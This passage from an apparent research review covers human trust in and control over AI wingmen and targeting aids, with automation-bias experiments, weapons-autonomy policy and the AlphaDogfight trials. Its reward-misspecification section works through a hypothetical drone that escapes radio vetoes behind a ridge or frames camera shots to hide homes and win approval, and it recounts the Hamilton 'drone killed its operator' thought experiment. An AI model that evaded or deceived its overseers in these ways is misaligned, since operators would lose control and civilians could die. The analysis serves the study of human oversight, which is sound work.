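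Pilots who tried an early version found the indicator of the agent's position useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The estimate of winning was difficult to compute and would help only if it was reliable. The warning of hard turns was not fully working, and Taylor expected it to matter more in a real aircraft, where the pilot would feel the turns. The team also had to slow the displays down because the agent reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than a person could follow.

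Taylor cites two earlier experiments to support such cues. In one, people who could see a system's confidence change over time calibrated their trust better than people who knew only its overall reliability. In the other, researchers used one of four kinds of cue to alert people when their trust seemed wrong, and every kind led to better calibration than no cue.

Both results depend on the cue being informative, and a precise but wrong number may do more harm than no number. In Scielzo and Lin's bad missions, the error came from the confidence score, and a participant who accepted the score without checking would have attacked decoys. Participants could avoid this by opening the readings from each aircraft, but that took time away from flying the F-16.

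Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, found that transparency can have drawbacks even for experienced aviators. Twenty-four US Army aviators each completed four sessions of a computer exercise with four simultaneous tasks. Software estimated their workload and determined when automation should take over some of the work. In half the sessions, a transparent display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, and in the other half an opaque display left these out. The researchers also varied whether the transfer to automation was voluntary or forced.

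The transparent display increased the aviators' workload and made them less efficient at multitasking. It did not significantly increase their trust (p = 0.098). They understood the situation and anticipated what would come next better with the opaque display. A likely explanation is that reading about the automation took attention away from the tasks.

Voluntary transfers had a much clearer effect on trust. When the aviators had a choice, they relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching a task it had already taken over. They also kept a better understanding of the situation during the transfer. The earlier experiments with adaptive automation left open whether operators should choose when they get help, and these findings support Freedy and colleagues' case for letting them choose.

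Vogl and colleagues recommend that designers normally use opaque displays and voluntary transfers, and offer explanations on demand or during particular phases of flight. This conflicts less with the earlier studies than it may seem to. The researchers who tested the four kinds of cue advised showing one only when a person's trust clearly needed correcting, and some of Taylor's pilots wanted to see the agent's assessment only when it was in trouble. In each case, the pilot gets information when it could change a decision and can otherwise ignore it.

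The Army exercise, however, was very different from commanding armed aircraft. Explanations are most valuable when an agent may be wrong in ways that the person can detect. An aviator who hands over a routine monitoring task may have little use for the automation's reasons, but a pilot whose wingman proposes to attack a vehicle may need to know which sensor identified it and how clearly. Tests of CCA displays will need agents that fail in realistic ways and a measure of whether pilots catch the failures.

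### A model of trust over time

A display that appears only when trust needs correcting requires a continuous estimate of trust. Pilots in combat cannot keep entering ratings, so some researchers try to predict trust from the agent's recent performance. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) built such a model from an experiment with 51 people in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*.

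Each participant supervised a group of robots searching a 50-by-50-kilometre region for 30 survivors. Participants could use a slider to spread the robots out, which made the search faster, or bring them together, which made them more likely to confirm that they had found someone. Participants also solved subtraction problems for points. They reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without a report.

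In its basic form, the model updates trust at regular intervals:

next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G

Performance is the rate at which the robots have recently found survivors, minus half their average rate since the start, so it is negative only when the recent rate drops below half the average. The constants A, B and G take one set of values when performance is negative and another when it is zero or positive. This lets the model represent someone who loses trust quickly and regains it slowly, which a model with a single set of constants cannot do. Further rules keep the estimate between 0% and 100%.

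If performance stayed constant, trust would approach a fixed level, at a speed determined by A. When A is 0.988, the gap between trust and that level shrinks by 1.2% at each step and halves in about 57 steps. When A is 0.997, it takes about 230 steps to halve.

Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person, then sorted people into three groups by their value of A. The last two columns give the approximate number of steps needed to close half the gap, calculated from the published values.

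| Group | Share of participants | A, poor performance | A, good performance | Steps, poor performance | Steps, good performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59% | 0.998 | 0.997 | 350 | 230 |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 0.988 | 0.997 | 57 | 230 |
| Optimistic | 8% | 0.996 | 0.971 | 170 | 24 |

The pessimists' trust responded about four times as fast to poor performance as to good, and the optimists showed the opposite pattern. The ambivalent group's trust responded to both at similar speeds, but the weight on performance (B) was nearly three times as large when performance was poor. If these differences are real, an interface designed for the average person would suit many pilots badly. After one bad recommendation, a pessimist might need evidence that the agent was working again, while an optimist might need a reminder that it had recently failed.

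The evidence for three distinct types is limited. The published percentages correspond to 29, 16 and four people, with the optimists being the group of four. For the pessimists, the model predicts slightly less trust when the robots do better within each condition. The pessimists were probably responding to something that the rate of finding survivors did not measure.

Williams and colleagues tested the predictions on a second session from the same participants. The group models had smaller maximum errors than a single model for everyone, and the models for pessimists and optimists also had smaller maximum errors than models fitted to individuals. They suggest that the individual models had been fitted to quirks of the first session that did not recur. But the largest error among four people will tend to be smaller than the largest among about 50, even if the model is no better. Comparing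 each model's average error for the same people would be fairer.

The team plans for the autonomous system to use such estimates to adjust its behaviour and guide the supervisor's trust towards an appropriate level. To do that safely, the system would need to estimate both its own reliability and the supervisor's trust accurately. If it overestimated its reliability, it would treat the supervisor's justified doubt as an error and try to correct it.

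## Do people keep control of the decision to use force?

Software that influences a pilot's trust might remove a justified doubt, and that doubt may be the only thing preventing a mistaken attack. US plans for uncrewed wingmen require a person to approve any use of weapons. Campaigners against autonomous weapons also want people to understand a weapon system's use of force, be able to influence it and be accountable for it. They call this meaningful human control. Governments and lawyers disagree about exactly what it requires.

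### Approving, refusing and answering for an attack

If a fighter pilot's display shows "Missile launcher, 91% confidence. Attack?" and the pilot presses "Yes", a person has approved the attack. But to refuse it for a good reason, the pilot would need evidence, such as a clear picture of the vehicle, and enough time to examine it. If the vehicle turns out to be a bus, someone must answer for the deaths. That might be the pilot, the commander who set the rules of engagement, or the officials who accepted software that mistakes buses for launchers.

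Engineers can find out whether an aircraft needs approval for each attack by reading its authority settings, and a simulation adds little to that. Simulation is much more useful for testing whether the approval step gives people real control. Researchers can vary the evidence people see, the seconds they have to decide, and the mistakes the agent makes. Counting the mistaken attacks that people stop and the sound ones that they block directly measures how well they judge which attacks to refuse.

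Simulations can hardly test responsibility, because participants do not have to explain their decisions to a court or a bereaved family. Researchers can ask participants whether they felt responsible, but people can feel responsible without being legally liable, or be liable without feeling responsible.

### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested how readily people give up their own judgement of a target when a machine disagrees. Each participant sent a simulated drone to 12 places. At each one, they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds apiece, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said from memory which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot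 then gave its opinion. The participant answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile or leave.

The robot disagreed with participants half the time, whether they were right or wrong, so its advice was no better than chance. When it introduced itself, it warned them that it could make mistakes and that the final decisions were theirs. Participants did not find out during the session which of their answers had been correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers also explained that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so never firing was not a safe choice.

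Holbrook and colleagues ran the task in a laboratory with undergraduates (average age 21) and online with US adults (average age 42).

| Result | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Choices to fire or leave that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
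| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98% of the time. The robot's appearance mattered little. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projected one. Online, people changed their answers in 65% of disagreements with a text-only machine and 68% of those with a talking humanoid.

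When the robot disagreed with them, the online participants did worse than if they had tossed a coin. They were usually right at first and the robot contradicted them at random, so it was usually wrong when it disagreed. Someone who always gave way to it online would have scored 35%. People who changed their answers as often as the participants did, but regardless of whether those answers were wrong, would have scored about 46% in the laboratory and 45% online. The laboratory participants scored higher than that, so they kept some ability to tell when the robot was mistaken. The online average shows no such ability, although in the researchers' statistical model, participants in both experiments were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

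Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable. People who changed their answers had been less confident in their first answer (49 out of 100 in the laboratory) than people who kept theirs (66). Online participants also rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Their only clue that it was useless was how often it disagreed. If a participant is right 72% of the time, a good robot is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be wrong in about 32% of cases, so the participant should expect about four disagreements in 12. The useless robot produced six, a difference that few people would notice.

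The experiments show that unsure people defer to a machine they know little about, but not that they would keep deferring after watching it fail. Scielzo and Lin's participants, who received a report after each decision, followed bad advice less often than good advice.

Participants were also less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", so the robot could more easily talk them out of an attack than into one. This is somewhat reassuring, but a pilot who believes that a missile site is about to fire on friendly aircraft may be easier to talk into an attack than out of one.

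None of the participants was recruited for military experience, and remembering a symbol on a still photograph is very different from identifying a vehicle. An operator with live video can look again, move the camera or ask for a second aircraft's view. Holbrook's participants could not look again because the symbol had vanished before the robot gave its opinion, and this probably made them more willing to defer. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to reproduce military target identification, and the reversal rates are not estimates of how often pilots would defer to a robot. The researchers call for tests with experienced personnel under realistic stress.

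### Strike planners and military cadets

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it properly, or to miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. Mary Cummings, one of the researchers behind the MIT experiment with four aircraft, also did work for the US Navy on controls for the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile. She used a diagram called a decision ladder, which sets out the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it, to identify which steps software could take over and which it should not. When she tested a simple version of a decision aid, she found a potential for automation bias.

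Time pressure may make automation bias more likely. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) studied people who planned missile strikes by matching missiles to missions with the help of software. Late in the session, the researchers changed the time requirements to put the planners under pressure. The planners then used the automation significantly more often, although their overall strategies did not change significantly. This shows that reliance on software can increase under time pressure even when people have no new reason to think it more accurate. It does not establish bias, because asking for more help is sensible if the help is good.

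*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment in which 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats in a realistic command simulation. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. Each cadet then faced a written dilemma about a war, with five options. These ranged from one in which all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live (about six million deaths) to one in which all the civilians would die and all the soldiers would live (about four million deaths).

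After the cadets had chosen, the assistant recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice, 49% of those with a robot assistant and 48% of those with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice.

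The robot's advice evidently still influenced the cadets after three months of working together, but the dilemma had no correct answer, so a change of mind was not a mistake. Because every cadet received advice, the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. The experiment is relevant to the limits a person sets for an attack, such as how much harm to civilians is acceptable. A pilot's answer to that might depend partly on what an assistant has just recommended. The experiment provides no evidence about whether cadets would wrongly accept that a bus was a launcher.

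Flying experience may not prevent automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concludes that the interface contributes to this bias even among highly trained pilots.

### How consent turns into routine

Suppose an agent proposes 100 attacks, of which 95 are correct. One pilot approves them all. Another examines each proposal carefully and rejects three of the five incorrect ones, but also four of the correct ones.

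| | Approves everything | Checks each proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Good attacks approved | 95 | 91 |
| Mistaken attacks stopped | 0 | 3 |
| Correct decisions in total | 95 | 94 |
| Mistaken attacks carried out | 5 | 2 |

The careful pilot makes fewer correct decisions and takes longer over them, so the pilot who had stopped checking would score higher if all errors counted equally. Checking would also seem unnecessary from day to day, because 19 checks out of 20 confirm what the agent proposed. Only the last row shows the benefit of checking. A single overall accuracy figure can therefore hide a loss of control, and researchers need to count mistaken attacks separately from missed targets.

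The interface can strengthen the habit. A display that puts a large "Approve" button beside a small link to the picture makes agreeing the quickest response, much as the preselected answers did in Rebensky's consent condition.

Sometimes the pilot doesn't have time to check each proposal properly. If several wingmen together send a proposal every 15 seconds and a proper check takes 20, a pilot with nothing else to do can check at most three in four. A pilot who can give them only a fifth of the time has three seconds for each. Every attack would still have a person's approval on record. QinetiQ's operators, who felt pressed by waiting agents, rejected proposals they could not judge. After weeks of mostly good proposals, the same pressure might lead a pilot to approve such proposals instead.

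Requiring a person to approve the use of a weapon, instead of only letting them veto it, does not guarantee that they will avoid automation bias. In two laboratory experiments on a supervisory task, the bias appeared whether the automated aid did a small or a large part of the work.

Researchers can test whether pilots keep control by planting mistaken proposals among sound ones and counting how many the pilots stop, but it is hard to choose how often the agent should be wrong. If it is wrong once in 100 proposals, 20 pilots who each judge 50 proposals will meet only ten mistakes between them, which is too few for a precise estimate. If one proposal in five is wrong, the pilots will soon become suspicious and behave differently from pilots who have seen an agent get almost everything right.

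### Designs that make people look first

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation, or showing the recommendation only when they ask for it. In an experiment they cite by Buçinca and others, such features, known as cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance on AI. However, the participants were planning healthy meals, a task that involved no enemy or imminent attack.

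Their own experiments suggest that deliberating first may not be enough. Every participant could study the returned photograph for as long as they liked and had to commit to an answer before hearing from the robot. Most still changed their answer when it disagreed. The procedure may have helped somewhat, but no group heard from the robot first, so there is nothing to compare it with.

Keeping the evidence on the screen seems more promising, because a pilot who disagrees with the agent can then look again. The QinetiQ and Mendes Pedro and Schulte designs both provide such images, but neither team has shown how many mistaken attacks this prevents. Researchers could find out at fairly low cost in a simulator by showing one group the picture before the agent's label, showing another group the label first, and counting the mistaken attacks in each.

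The order matters because a label can shape what a person sees in a picture. Someone who has just read "launcher" may mistake a ladder on a lorry's roof for a launch rail, when they might have noticed the ladder if they had seen the picture first. But a pilot who must form an opinion of every picture before reading its label has to do some of the work that the automation was supposed to save, so designers might reserve the procedure for attacks.

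It is easy to add a ten-second delay before the pilot can press "Approve". The delay would prevent a reflex press, but a pilot who spends it avoiding a missile has not examined the target, and if the target is a real launcher, it may fire in the meantime. Sending the aircraft's camera ahead gives the pilot time to examine the target without delaying the attack.

Designers could also require pilots to give a reason, for example by marking the part of the image that identifies the vehicle as a launcher. This would leave a useful record for an investigator, but pilots might come to give reasons without much thought, especially if the software offered a list of acceptable ones. Tossell's cadets had to explain their choices after receiving advice, and about half changed their choice anyway. They wrote about outcomes, the duty to protect people, personal values and trust in their teammate. Since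 all of them had to explain themselves, the experiment cannot show whether writing a reason made them more resistant to the advice. It would be a better test of the idea to have pilots give a reason before they see the recommendation.

### What governments and their critics want

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 by Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, adds that the directive covers testing and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways. The department updated the directive in January 2023. *DOD Updates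 Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the new version still requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

The word "appropriate" does not specify how a commander must exercise judgement. A commander might approve each attack, or decide beforehand what kinds of target an aircraft may attack, where and for how long. Other Western policies are just as flexible. According to The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, the British armed forces work to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. Wider British defence policy refers to "meaningful human control", but exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". None of these phrases specifies how many seconds a pilot needs to decide or how clear the pilot's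 picture of the situation must be.

US policy began to shift in 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April but did not publish. The doctrine anticipates a move from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and accepts that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice.

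The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. As of early October 2026 it was unclear whether the update had been published. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A system whose operator approves no attacks but can halt the next one might meet that definition. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter released by his office against any revision that would shorten testing or limit people's ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

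The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants binding international rules. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of attacks, along with effective human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. The Congressional Research Service reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations favour regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant".

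Defenders of autonomy reply that the law governs the effects and planning of an attack, and does not require a person to approve each one. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. On a SEAD mission, a commander might let an aircraft attack any radar of a particular military type that transmits inside a marked area of empty desert during the next 20 minutes. The commander has made the important decisions before take-off, and a pilot who approved each attack from a blurred picture might only add delay. Some defenders also expect fewer civilian deaths. According to the White House memorandum, AI can enable more precise operations, and targeting experts told Bloomberg that automated checks against public maps might flag errors for a person to review.

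Both sides accept limits set in advance, and the ICRC's proposed limits on area and duration closely resemble those in the desert example. They disagree about whether such limits can replace a person's judgement during the attack, and whether the limits should bind every state. The case for prior limits is strongest when little can change after the commander sets them. If a family camps beside the radar ten minutes later, the order still permits the attack, unless the aircraft can recognise the family and has instructions to hold fire.

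### What an experiment can add to the dispute

Defenders of autonomy often claim that a machine can be more accurate than a person, and campaigners often assume that a person's approval makes an attack safer. A simulation can test both claims by giving the same targets to people alone, the agent alone, and people who approve the agent's proposals. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, people alone were right 72% of the time and the robot was right about half the time. Together they were right about 63% of the time, averaging the cases in which the robot agreed and disagreed, which was better than the robot alone but worse than people alone.

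The result could reverse with a better agent. If the agent were right 95% of the time and the pilot often wrongly overruled it, requiring approval might increase mistaken attacks. Researchers would have to test each combination of agent, interface and time limit, because no single experiment can establish that human approval always helps or always hinders.

Experiments can also help show what the rules should cover. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the weapon system should include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. When Holbrook's robot disagreed with people's decisions about the missile, they reversed most of them, even though the robot had no authority to fire. A policy that regulated only the final launch would not cover the robot's influence on those decisions.

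The same method could test whether people supervising an attack with preset limits notice that circumstances have changed. A researcher could add the family beside the radar at a random moment, then record how many supervisors see it and how many stop the aircraft in time. The results would help show how large an area or how long a period a single order can safely cover.

A lower error rate in simulation would not address the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Nor could an experiment determine how many mistaken attacks a commander may accept to save friendly troops.

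Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that military decision aids can weaken their users' sense of moral responsibility. Researchers can test part of this in a simulator by asking participants whose fault an error was. They can also check whether an investigator could use the log to reconstruct what the pilot saw. But if the investigator finds that the pilot had three seconds to decide and saw a label but no picture, a court might still hold the pilot responsible for pressing "Yes", or might blame the commander who sent the pilot out with that display, and the choice depends on law and morality.

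## What do learned air-combat agents do in simulation?

To train a learned agent, engineers choose what to reward, let the agent practise in a simulator, and find out how it fights by watching it. In most of the experiments on trust and control, by contrast, researchers decided beforehand how the agent would behave and when it would be wrong.

### How an agent learns to fight

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The simulator computes what happens next and returns a number, called the reward. Over a great many attempts, the training software adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, so that the agent collects more reward over the whole fight.

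Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe an agent that Lockheed Martin trained for simulated dogfights, close-range fights between aircraft within sight of each other. The agent's inputs included the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. It moved an F-16's flight controls and throttle 50 times per simulated second.

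The simulator rewarded an agent only for damaging the opponent, which an untrained agent hardly ever does. An agent can't learn if it never receives a reward, so the engineers added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent, and penalties for mistakes, such as flying too low. Engineers call this reward shaping. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the fights, and the team kept adjusting the rewards in response.

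The policies flew differently because they were rewarded differently. One earned points for getting into a position behind the opponent from which the opponent could not dislodge it. Two others earned points for aiming at the opponent, whichever way the opponent was facing, and learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

Lockheed then trained a fourth policy, the selector, which chose among these three ten times a second. The selector might use one policy to gain a good position and another to attack. The engineers could add a new policy for a situation the agent handled badly, without retraining the others. They could also see which policy was active at each moment, which gave them a rough idea of what the aircraft's maneuvers were for.

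The agent began with easy, scripted opponents. It later faced about 30 different opponents as well as versions of itself (self-play). The training software gave it more matches against the opponents that were hardest for it. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent, but the agent may learn to exploit habits that only versions of itself have. Training against a variety of other opponents reduces this risk.

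Pope and colleagues tested successive versions of their agent against two of their own single policies, with 100 matches against each. The first version with a selector won 99 matches and lost 87. The version they entered in the contest won 127 and lost 42. They also used the first version as a third opponent. It beat itself 58 to 18, which is puzzling because each starting position appeared twice with the sides swapped, so wins and losses should have been about equal. The results against the single policies are therefore better evidence of progress, though Lockheed chose which version to enter partly based on these same tests.

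The computer that ran the agent could affect who won. When the engineers moved the same software to a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about one part in a million, and over thousands of decisions these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting the numbers off after a few decimal places.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The contest was DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which led into the Air Combat Evolution programme and its real-cockpit studies of pilots' trust. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), eight teams spent less than a year developing their agents. The teams were Lockheed Martin, Heron Systems, PhysicsAI, Aurora Flight Sciences, SoarTech, Perspecta Labs, EpiSys Science and the Georgia Tech Research Institute.

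After two preliminary rounds, the final took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020) reports that on the first day, the agents fought five kinds of opponent written by the organisers, including a "zombie" that flew like a cruise missile. On the second day they fought each other, and the best four went through to the third. Heron, a company with about 30 employees, beat Aurora and then Lockheed.

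Heron's agent then faced an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. It won all five rounds, and Banger did not land a shot. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent, which came second, also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

According to the Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative news organisation, Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy training rules normally forbid pilots to come within 500 feet of each other or to attack head-on. The rules prevent accidents, but distance also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. Heron's agent scored 213 kills and suffered 16 losses against the other agents.

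Ben Bell, a machine-learning engineer at Heron, explained this aggression in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. The agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and protecting itself, so it would accept a 51% chance of a kill. This policy makes sense for winning the most simulated rounds, but in a real war, an air force would lose almost as many aircraft as it destroyed if the other 49% of such fights ended in defeat. Bell said that Heron could make the agent more cautious by giving more weight to its own safety.

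### Reading the 5–0 score

The agents were very good at the contest DARPA set. Five rounds against one pilot is a small sample, and a pilot with a 30% chance of winning each round would still lose all five about 17% of the time. But Banger never scored a hit, and Lockheed's agent had the same result, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The agents had a large information advantage in that contest. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and damage, with no sensor errors, while Banger had to work most of this out by looking through a virtual-reality headset. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that perceiving what the adversary is doing is the hardest part of a dogfight.

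The simulated gun also suited software. It did damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone in front of the aircraft's nose. The simulation left out the bullets' flight time, and Pressman (2020) compares the weapon to a laser beam in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*. An agent that corrects its aim 50 times a second can hold an opponent inside that cone much more steadily than a person can, and Bell said that better aim had won Heron many of its fights with Lockheed.

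The simulation helped the pilot by sparing him the physical strain of flight. In the last round, Banger made several turns at 9 G, which would have been very hard on his body in a real aircraft.

The score does not show how much of the agents' success came from better decisions and how much from perfect information and steady aim. Researchers could separate these by giving the same agent the delayed and uncertain data that real sensors provide, or by limiting its aiming precision. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) credits Heron's win to both aiming and decision-making. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who had managed the programme at DARPA, told Pressman on the day of the match that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone".

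The contest also covered only a small part of air combat. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat*, there were no missiles or radar, and neither side had a wingman or had to consider rules of engagement or fuel. A pilot flying with a CCA wingman would need it to handle all of these. Agents from Air Combat Evolution later fought crewed F-16s in the air, but officials would not say who won, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

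### When the best score is the wrong behaviour

The near-collisions are a mild example of a general problem called reward misspecification, in which the behaviour that earns the most points differs from the behaviour the designers want. The engineers built an agent that could win dogfights, as they intended, but the contest's scoring did not penalise flying through debris or breaking a training rule, so the agent had no incentive to avoid either.

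This could affect human control. Suppose engineers train a combat drone for missions to suppress enemy air defenses, in which it attacks each missile site it finds unless the operator vetoes the attack by radio. It earns 10 points for each site destroyed. A typical training mission has ten sites, and the operator vetoes four of the attacks because there are homes nearby. If the drone stays in radio range and obeys the vetoes, it destroys six sites and earns 60 points.

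Now suppose that on a few early missions the agent happens to fly behind a ridge where the radio does not work. No vetoes reach it there, so it destroys all ten sites and earns 100 points, less 5 for the extra fuel. Because those missions score well, training makes the detour more common, whether or not the agent has any concept of disobedience.

The engineers notice and add a penalty for losing radio contact. The table shows the agent's score for each choice under different penalties, and under a rule that the weapon can fire only if the operator has approved the attack.

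| Training rule | Sites | Vetoed or refused | Score in radio range | Score behind the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 4 | 60 | 95 |
| 20-point penalty | 10 | 4 | 60 | 75 |
| 40-point penalty | 10 | 4 | 60 | 55 |
| 40-point penalty | 20 | 8 | 120 | 155 |
| No attack without approval | 10 | 4 | 60 | −5 |
| No attack without approval | 20 | 8 | 120 | −5 |

A penalty of 20 points is too small to change the agent's best choice. A penalty of 40 works on the usual mission but fails on one with twice as many sites, where avoiding eight vetoes gains the agent 80 points and it again does better behind the ridge. Engineers who tested only the usual mission might wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem. The agent will go behind the ridge whenever it gains more points there than the penalty takes away.

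The approval rule is a hard constraint that makes an unapproved attack impossible, however many points the attack would earn, so the agent gains nothing by flying behind the ridge. With this rule, the engineers have changed the level of human authority from veto to consent.

However, a constraint covers only what its designers thought of. The agent still earns 10 points for each approved attack, so it could raise its score by getting more of them approved. If it also controls the camera, it might learn to photograph each site from the side that hides the homes. The operator would then approve all ten attacks, and the log would record a human decision for each one.

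In Lockheed's tests, a training penalty for flying low did not always keep agents above the minimum altitude. An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost the match, and the engineers also gave Lockheed's agent a penalty that rose steeply as it neared that height. In 300 test matches, the version they entered never went below 1,000 feet, but its opponents, all trained with a similar penalty, did so eight times. On the last day of the AlphaDogfight final, one of the four finalists crashed three times.

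A hard constraint on height would be separate software that overrides any command that would take the aircraft too low, so the agent could not gain points by flying below the limit. The software could still fail if its height reading was wrong or if it acted too late for the aircraft to pull up.

### The drone that did not attack its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story much like the example above at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. It became world news at the start of June. According to the Irish Times (2023), he described a simulated test in which a drone earned points for destroying air defences and, when its operator told it not to attack a threat, "killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective".

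In the second half of the story, the trainers taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator. Aviacionline, an aviation news site, quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone then attacked the communication tower that the operator used to call off its attacks.

The Society's summary of the talk, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (2023), also described this as a simulated test. The Air Force then denied that any such simulation had taken place. Vice (2023) changed its story and headline twice on 2 June, first after the denial and again hours later, after the Society said Hamilton had misspoken.

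Hamilton told the Society that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The War Zone, a defence news site, also quotes him as saying that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". He also said nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved. As a thought experiment, it illustrates the same point about penalties as the ridge example. Penalizing the drone for killing its operator does not remove the reward for escaping the operator's orders, and the drone can also get that reward by destroying the tower.

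The story leaves out details that determine whether its outcome is plausible. Silencing the operator would help the drone only if it could attack without hearing from them. If it needed approval for each target, it could earn no more points after killing the operator. The simulator would also have to include the operator and the tower as objects that the drone could destroy, and the drone would have to attack them often enough during training to learn that doing so raised its score. A designer who saw that happen could change the rules long before anyone gave the software a real weapon.

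Agents have exploited badly chosen rewards in real simulations, though with lower stakes than in Hamilton's scenario. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Unlike Hamilton's drone, the boat existed as software, and a recording of its behavior was publicly available.

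### Open environments and their opponents

Much of the early work on learned air combat used simulators that outsiders could not obtain, so nobody else could check the results. Several research groups have since released their own simulators. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) presents Tunnel, a small open-source program that combines a model of the F-16's flight with a standard reinforcement learning toolkit. Users can change the boundaries, targets, adversaries and sensors. In a week-long demonstration, Search compared several training methods, types of information given to the agent and ways of presenting the threat. Search argues that such changes can take months in other simulators.

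*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes a larger open environment for combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on radar and long-range missiles. The agent decides when to fire and chooses changes in heading, height and speed, which a conventional flight controller carries out, whereas Lockheed's agent moved the flight controls itself. In *BVR Sim*, the simulator chooses the target and the weapon, so an agent could not learn to attack its operator there.

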